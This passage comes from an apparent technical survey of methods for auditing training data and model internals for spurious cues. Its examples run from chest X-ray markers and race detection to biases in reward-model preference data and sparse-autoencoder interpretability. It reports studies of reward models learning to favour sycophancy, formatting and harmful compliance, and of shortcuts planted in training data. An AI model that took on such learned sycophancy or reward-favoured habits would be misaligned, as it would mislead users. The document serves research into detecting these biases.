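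DeGrave and colleagues examined both the networks and the data to find out what the networks were using. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. To examine the data, they trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Training also required an image that passed through both generators to come back nearly unchanged, which discourages needless edits. The remaining edits show how the two sets of images differ. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also the markers and the image borders.

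This second method doesn't use the classifier, so by itself it finds only correlations. But the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the edits included most of what they relied on. Because the generators changed lungs and markers together, the researchers still had to test the markers separately.

To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners multiplied its odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, so they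 show that the cues can change the output drastically, but not how often they do.

Tests at new hospitals would have missed part of the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered the chest from the front or the back, even in images from hospitals that were not in the training data. If such a property is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and the test hospitals, a network that relies on it will also do well on the external test.

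### Ink on skin lesions

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues studied how this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's news report, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the markings raised the melanoma scores and significantly lowered the classifier's specificity, the share of harmless moles it recognises as harmless.

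Comparing a model's scores for marked and unmarked moles requires only queries, so it can be done with a commercial product whose training images outsiders can rarely inspect. An investigator who had those images could count how often ink appeared beside melanomas and beside harmless moles. The counts would help explain why marked moles score higher, but would not measure how much higher. A heatmap might highlight the ink, but that might not mean the model relies on it, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps also highlighted visible tags in normal models.

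### Screening a dataset before training

Several groups have tried to inspect training data systematically. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) and its successor, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), score every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the scanner or the patient's age, on *utility* and *detectability*. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a candidate cue.

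One can measure utility by the mutual information between an attribute A and the label Y,

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. In the invented collection, the uncertainty about whether a lung is collapsed is 0.97 bits. It falls to 0.50 bits on average once one knows whether there is a drain, so the drain has a utility of 0.47 bits. A scanner number that appears equally often with and without a collapse would have a utility of zero, however easy it is to detect.

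Detectability improves on the word counts used for text because it rules out correlations that a network can't detect in the image and so can't learn as cues. The method also works for subtle cues. Pavlak and colleagues planted almost invisible artifacts and checked the screening against hundreds of trained models, and it reliably identified the artifacts that caused bias. This problem is much easier than the one Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants, though, because the auditor has a record of which images contain the artifact. The NIH test set had no such record for drains until a radiologist made one by hand.

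Networks can detect some properties from the images when no record of them exists. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast, and tests whether they can distinguish COVID-positive from COVID-negative images. They could on COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. None of the explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried could detect a blurred background as a cue, whereas here a difference in sharpness was detectable from the data. But this approach tests only properties that someone has thought of, so a negative result doesn't rule out differences in others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* uses less specific automatic checks to select images for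 a person to review before training.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes both metadata audits and clustering by activations. Metadata audits divide images by their records, so they miss whatever nobody recorded. Clustering may miss differences in how the hospital took the image, because training pushes a network to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task. The objection to clustering is weaker for unintended cues than for other causes of error, because a network that relies on a drain or a hospital token has to represent it somewhere, although not necessarily strongly enough to form a cluster.

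### A cue that nobody has isolated

Race is the hardest known case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the networks had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on images from the same source as the training images, and averaged 0.96 or more on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell race from such images.

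The researchers first tested explanations based on the patients' records. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Disease may still contribute, because a network trained on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75.

Next they altered the images. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95. When they filtered out everything but fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the pictures as X-rays, but the networks still performed well. They also divided the images into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Covering the regions that heatmaps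 highlighted reduced performance, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above.

Where hospitals record race, someone inspecting the data can easily count patients by race, and a metadata audit would flag race as highly detectable in the images. But the audit would not show which image features reveal it, and looking at the images would not help. The usual counterfactual test is also impossible because no one knows which pixels to change. Heatmaps fail too, because the information seems to be spread across the whole image.

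Methods that work on activations have an advantage here because an investigator can fit a concept direction from the recorded labels alone, shift a diagnostic network's activations along it, and see whether the diagnosis changes. But if the groups also differ in age or disease, the direction will partly represent those differences, a problem Kim and colleagues also met with pictures of CEOs.

Gichoya and colleagues write that diagnostic networks appear to use this information about race, but they base this on earlier reports of unequal accuracy and did not test it in their own experiments. A later review of the literature, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), concludes that racial shortcut learning is minor, if it happens at all. It reports that the gaps in diagnosis tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the distribution of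 diseases, and that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

The comparison with photographs supports only the conclusion that training on diagnosis added little information about race. A network could still use the information that was already there. Unequal error rates do not prove that a network relies on race either. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) argues that such differences arise at the shared decision threshold, the single cut-off that turns everyone's scores into diagnoses.

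Researchers have made some progress on what the cue might be. The same review reports that the distribution of grey levels alone, without any anatomy, is enough to identify race, and that the patient's position relative to the beam is a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, took the images it classified most confidently, and described in words how the groups differed. It attributes the predictions largely to non-biological causes, such as how the hospital took the image. Because this method finds candidate cues by comparing images, each one still needs to be tested. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was less accurate, did not carry over well to other institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders. Gichoya and colleagues' X-ray networks did carry over,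 so a cue from image acquisition could explain their predictions only if hospitals share the practices that produce it.

### Looking for cues inside X-ray networks

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the component that responds to text on an X-ray. Transformers divide an image into patches and use *attention heads* to set how much information to take from each patch. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, one of the 144 heads attended mainly to the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over that corner with plausible tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and did not rise in the others.

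Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a network fine-tuned to diagnose chest diseases. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had attended to the corner and for 5.2% of the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other components carry the same information, and that inspecting the mechanism reveals a danger which tests of the output miss. But the classifier may not rely on the text, a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well. Their painting test measured attention, not diagnoses. Comparing diagnoses before and after painting over the text would help to decide between the two explanations.

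Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, went from finding cues to removing the network's reliance on them. They chose 1,152 training images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, so that 576 showed both a drain and a collapsed lung and 576 showed neither. Counting the images would reveal this correlation immediately. But reweighting or deleting examples cannot help, because no image shows a collapsed lung without a drain, so the network has no such example from which to learn the difference.

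Their classifier was a linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest X-rays whose weights they left unchanged. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites RAD-DINO's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of 12,288. Keep the 120 features that best separate collapsed lungs from the rest.
2. For each feature, give a language model the five training images that activate it most, with the active area highlighted. Ask for a score from 0 (evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (spurious cue).
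3. Use the features that score 8 or more to rank a separate set of 600 X-rays, and pair high-ranking images with low-ranking ones that have the same diagnosis.
4. Average the difference in activations over the pairs to get a cue direction v, and add further directions in which the differences vary.
5. Train the classifier with a penalty for depending on these directions.

For a linear classifier with the score s = w·z + b, where z is the vector of activations, moving z one unit along v changes the score by w·v. The simplest penalty therefore adds λ(w·v)² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. This penalty is zero when w is perpendicular to v. RAD-DINO still represents the drain then, but moving z along v no longer changes the classifier's score.

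The language model marked 38 features as spurious when the prompt described such cues only in general terms and did not mention drains. These features included drains crossing the chest, heart-monitor leads, printed text and a black strip at the bottom of the image. When the prompt named the drain problem, the model marked 24. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a language model can name such features, and that ten features could preserve up to 87.8% of a medical network's performance on later tasks.

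With ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four groups (with or without a collapsed lung, and with or without a chest drain). Training it on equal numbers from each group raised this to 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%, using directions from either prompt. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the features included several different cues.

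This is good evidence that the selected features carried the shortcut, since changing the classifier's dependence on them changed its errors in the expected way. The repaired classifier is still poor. Guessing would give about 50% in every group, and each group has 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points. The procedure, called "autonomous reliance shaping", also depended more on knowledge of drains than its name suggests. The language model received no drain labels, but Fel and colleagues used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the settings, including the number of directions.

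RAD-DINO may also have had an advantage on these images because it had probably seen many of them during pretraining, though without diagnoses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports that all 29,318 of its CheXpert test images were on the list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO, and Fel and colleagues' test patients come from the same collection. Images from a hospital outside the pretraining data would be a harder test of whether the features still separate drains from disease.

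## Auditing the preference data behind reward models

Preference data record which of two responses someone chose but not why, whereas a set of chest X-rays comes with diagnoses that at least state what a classifier should detect. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a typical way to collect preference data. Visitors to a website run by the French government type a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed language models side by side and vote for one. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. A vote does not show whether the visitor chose an answer because it was correct or because it was long, polite or neatly laid out.

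### How pairs of responses become a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises each chosen response's score relative to that of the rejected one.

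This formula has no term for quality. Suppose people choose the list in 60% of the pairs where only one response is a bulleted list, and the reward model can detect nothing else that predicts their choice. The loss is then lowest when the model scores a list w points higher, where σ(w) = 0.6, so w = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The result is the same whether people like lists or the better-informed responses happened to use them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wanted small classes, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as an equally plausible reason.

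Reinforcement learning on these scores can also exaggerate people's preference for lists. People chose lists in only 60% of pairs, but when two responses differ only in layout, the list always scores 0.41 points higher. A language model trained on the scores may therefore learn to write lists almost always.

### Reading the pairs by hand

Much of the published auditing concerns HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 pairs of model responses that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. For the "helpful" part, crowd workers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful response. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two.

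In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen responses in the harmless part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Only 11.8% were what the dataset's makers presumably wanted, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less harmful than the rejected responses. A reward model trained on this data could learn to give incoherent answers high scores.

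Counting words in the prompts revealed another possible cue. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, while "old" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the data and report that the models' tendency to refuse innocent requests differed between demographic groups.

For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 HH-RLHF examples and found that over 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 texts from the same dataset with the human value each one expressed. Information seeking was the most common (37%), and justice and rights the least (3%). But they labelled both chosen and rejected texts, so their figures describe what the conversations are about and don't explain why one response was chosen over the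 other.

How much annotators agree depends on what they have to decide. After discussing their categories at length, the five researchers on Obi and colleagues' team reached an agreement of 0.85 on 200 shared texts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who choose between two responses agree much less. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting choices in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, with agreement of 0.27 on a similar scale, and 0.39 in another dataset, HelpSteer2. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, but this is a raw percentage, and two people choosing at random would agree on about half. Language models agreed with one another on more than 90%, which may mean that they judge more carefully or that they have the same biases.

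### Testing properties one at a time

Someone who already suspects that a property influences preference labels can count how often annotators prefer the response that has it. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length, an early suspect, correlates with those labels. Sharma and colleagues examined *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). If annotators choose agreeable responses more often, a reward model trained on their choices will reward agreement.

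An investigator can test several properties at once with a regression that predicts the label from the differences between the two responses. A regression that includes both length and list formatting separates their effects, but an omitted property can still distort the result. Matched pairs, which are edited to differ in only one property, avoid this problem to the extent that the editing changes nothing else.

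*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses matched pairs to compare training labels, human judgements and trained models. It studies five properties: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). The four reward models in the study were all trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

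For each property, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o, a language model, answer each one. Following Reber and colleagues, they then had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to strengthen the property, and rewrite the result to weaken it. The two rewrites formed a matched pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

They also counted the properties in 2,500 training pairs to see what the models could have learned. When only one response was a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A person reading the pairs would not notice the preference for jargon. In 200 such pairs, annotators would choose the response with jargon about 109 times, which could easily be chance (z ≈ 1.2). Reaching a z of 3 would take about 1,200 pairs.

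On the matched pairs, people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions (the average correlation between having more of a property and being preferred was −0.12), while the reward models tended to score them higher (+0.36). For example, the models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that a reward model can amplify a weak pattern in its training labels into a strong preference. If so, an auditor who finds only a small correlation in the data can't assume its effect on the model will be small.

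The evidence for amplification is clearest for lists, which won 65.5% of the time in the training pairs and 89.5% of the time when the models scored matched pairs. Such an increase is expected, because even a small lead decides a comparison when all else is equal. People also chose lists about as often as the models did when the two responses differed in little else. Amplification describes jargon less well. The models preferred it in 47.5% of matched pairs, below its share in the training labels but far above the 20.9% among human judges. The models seem not to have learned that people dislike too much jargon.

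The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that, with ties excluded, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 57% of the vagueness pairs. The three judges of the vagueness pairs were researchers on the study.

They then tried to correct the models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the property, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The property now appeared only in responses that lost. Between 500 and 1,000 altered pairs per property, in some cases with ordinary pairs mixed in, changed the reward models as follows, in percentage points:

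| Property | Preference for the altered response | Disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were statistically significant. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not favoured the property more than people did, so the correction made them favour it too little.

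The correction does not prove that the original labels caused the biases, because counterexamples would weaken a preference regardless of its source. These reward models started as pretrained language models, which may already have had the same preferences. General-purpose language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, which matters when such models supply the preference labels.

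### Finding properties that nobody listed

All of these tests start from a list of suspected cues. One reward signal turned out to favour mentions of goblins, which few people would have thought to list.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model draw up the list. Constitutional AI gives a model written principles and asks it to judge responses by them. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and recover principles that would explain them:

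1. Show a language model one pair and its label, and ask for principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response.
2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Ask the model which response each principle favours in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there.
4. Keep the principles that match more labels than they contradict. By default, drop those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

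A language model then labels pairs using only these principles, and its agreement with the original labels shows how well the principles explain them. Findeis and colleagues first planted three preferences in 30 artificial pairs: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The recovered principles often came close to the planted ones. In a harder test, they reversed all the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs, and generated principles from half of the pairs. On the other half, a language model agreed with 61% of the reversed labels when given the principles, compared with 34% without them.

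To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A principle that favours overly long responses matched 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and controversial topics. One that favours numbered lists matched about 72% of the PRISM labels where it applied. These figures are correlations, and a different set of principles might explain the same labels equally well. The method also proposes each principle from a single pair, so it may miss a pattern that occurs across many pairs but looks trivial in each one.

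In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learn candidate properties from all the pairs together. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's to represent how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each difference as a sum of about four features from a dictionary of 32. A language model describes each feature based on five pairs in which that feature is strong, and a second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's answers correlate with the feature's actual values.

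So far the method has not used the labels, so a developer can run it before paying any annotators. If no pair contains one formal and one informal response, for example, the labels can't reveal a preference for formality. The last step brings in the labels through a regression,

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of one feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β is positive if the property tends to win between responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets and found preferences that often differed between them. The table gives the change in a response's chance of winning when it has the property, in percentage points.

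| Dataset | Property | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The sustainability result illustrates how an unintended cue can arise. Three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The annotators probably rejected it because that advice was irrelevant to the request.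 But a reward model could learn to penalise the topic itself, including in answers to people who ask about it.

The refusals on LMArena were a more immediate problem. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response usually declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request, the other complied, and the user chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena data, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the feature and trained again, the score rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics, did not detectably change.

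Retraining makes this much stronger evidence than a regression coefficient, since it shows that changing these labels changes the reward model. It doesn't measure how much harm the original labels did, because the swapped pairs also train the model to reward refusals. Deleting the pairs would have come closer to measuring that harm.

The same researchers compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten properties from each on five datasets. Of their 50 properties, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the older method's, which also missed the LMArena users' dislike of refusals. The older method did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight of its properties and four of the newer method's remained significant when one regression included both sets.

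The newer method also misses a good deal, as shown by comparing how well its 32 features and a reward model trained on the same pairs predict the labels. On LMArena the features had an AUC of 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, but on HH-RLHF the figures were 0.587 and 0.789. The features therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. Some of it may depend on the prompt, which the embeddings leave out. For instance, it is often impossible to tell whether a response agrees with the user without knowing what the user wrote. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so one can learn little about factual errors from their results. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a different method, whose 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among language-model responses. Predictive data debugging, by contrast, searches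 the pairs using a model's own activations.

### Where reward models depart from their labels

Even a complete description of the labels would not show what a reward model learned from them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a public reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The first scored the chosen response higher in 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and the second did so in 74%. The second version still disagreed with 26% of the labels it had trained on, and in 8% of pairs only the first version agreed with the label.

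Many of these contradictions may be due to bad labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which responses were helpful and harmless. Its judgments matched the human label in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model trained on that dataset contradicted. A language model trained on the data with these labels reversed won 55.7% of comparisons with a baseline model, while one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. On a dataset of summaries, the gain was less than one point. A reward model that contradicts a label may thus have learned the general pattern and ignored a labeling mistake.

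Revel and colleagues also regressed the scores of both versions on 19 named properties of the responses. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other listed properties being equal, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. Eloquence was associated with a score 1.40 points higher before training and 0.81 points higher after. These results compare different texts, so they are not a counterfactual test. But if the model does reward eloquence, it learned to do so before training on HH-RLHF, and an audit of that dataset alone would miss the source.

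## Reading features and activations inside language models

A model's activations can reflect anything it learned from any dataset or stage of training, but they are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Sparse autoencoders break these activations into features, and natural language autoencoders describe them in text. A person or another model then searches the results for anything that should not matter to the task.

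### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a network represents more properties than a layer has activations. Each property has its own direction, and the directions can overlap without much confusion because any one text involves only a few of the properties.

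A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. For a vector of activations x, its *encoder* computes how strongly each feature in a large dictionary is present:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The *decoder* rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b_dec.

Here dⱼ, a column of W_dec, is the direction of feature j. Training minimises the average of

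‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer has two activations, x = (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours the second option, which uses only one feature. Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations, and aimed for between 80 and 320 active features at a time.

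The features are identified only by number. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common. Switching the feature off also helps, by showing which words become more or less likely in the model's output without it.

Automatic feature labels can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that one feature almost perfectly separated places in Italy from other places, although its label described names of researchers and scientific authors. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly but did not respond to the French translation at all, a limit that a label based on English examples would not reveal.

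### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to find and remove an unintended cue. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting the examples therefore could not help, as with Fel and colleagues' X-rays.

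Their method, SHIFT, first looks for the features that affect the classifier's answers. The effect of a feature with strength f on a measure m, such as the loss, is

m(x with f set to 0) − m(x).

Measuring this separately for every feature would take too many runs, so they estimated it from gradients. The simplest estimate is −f × ∂m/∂f, which is how much m would change if f went to zero and the slope stayed constant. They used a more accurate version that averages the slope over several steps, as integrated gradients do for pixels.

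This left 67 features. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender when "professor" is read as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

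| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies, but it did not return to relying on gender. Removing single neurons (individual activations) worked much less well, even though they used gender labels to help choose which ones to remove. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so they could not judge them by inspection.

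These results are good evidence that the removed features carried the cue, but weaker evidence that removing it requires an SAE. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple. It reports an experiment on another model, in which researchers removed gender-related words from the biased training set and trained a classifier on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the network's first layer. This classifier reached 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data.

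SHIFT can in principle expose a cue that nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires already knowing the cue. The experiment did not test whether SHIFT can do this, because Marks and colleagues had built the gender cue into the training set. Someone who did not know about the cue would probably have noticed it from the list of features, but a count of words by label would also have put "she" near the top.

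### Attention heads that respond to actors' names

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked for the parts of a network that process a cue. They planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One name occurred only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

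This was enough to make the model rely strongly on the actors' names. Replacing the original actor in positive reviews with the "negative" one lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%.

To locate the mechanism they used *path patching*, which needs three runs of the model:

1. Run the review with the planted name.
2. Run it with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the activations.
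3. Run the review with the planted name again, but replace the activations of one component with those stored from the random name.

If the output moves towards the result for the random name, that component helped carry the cue's effect. One attention head in the last layer had the largest effect, and two heads in the layer before had smaller effects. These heads attended more to the planted name than to random names, and their output directly pushed the prediction towards one label. They depended mainly on the network's first multilayer perceptron layer, which processes each token separately.

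Eshuijs and colleagues then ran positive reviews with a random name, replacing only the activations along this route with those from the run with the "negative" name. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy. When they switched off the heads they had identified, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. Most of the remaining effect was in negative reviews, where the "positive" name still lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

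Path patching requires knowing the cue, because someone has to supply a version of the text without it. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore also developed a score for every token in a review. It multiplies how much an attention head attends to the token by how strongly the information the head takes from that token favours one label. The score separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, but it needs one run, while LIME needs 3,000 altered copies of the review. In unmodified reviews, the score also picked out explicit ratings such as "4/10".

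Counting would also have exposed the names. Even if the 72 training reviews were split equally between the two names, each name would have a z of 6.0 on Gardner and colleagues' test, above their threshold of about 5. But counting can miss a weaker cue. In another experiment, each name occurred in only 0.1% of the reviews, and 80% of those had the matching label. With about 25 occurrences, each name would have a z of only 3.0, yet the name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

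### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

SAE features may not be the properties the network uses. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a good result. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, so an SAE might well miss a rare cue such as an actor's name.

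They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. On standard tests these came close to fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting named concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a concept without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

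Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. One of their three random versions is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because it could still learn a lot. Each of its directions could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction can meet that limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the start, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in a layer with 2,304 activations.

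It is also unclear whether SAEs do anything that simpler tools cannot. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that detects a named property from activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes and other standard classifiers on 113 datasets. Adding the SAE probes to an investigator's set of methods slightly lowered average performance and did not help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Their team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

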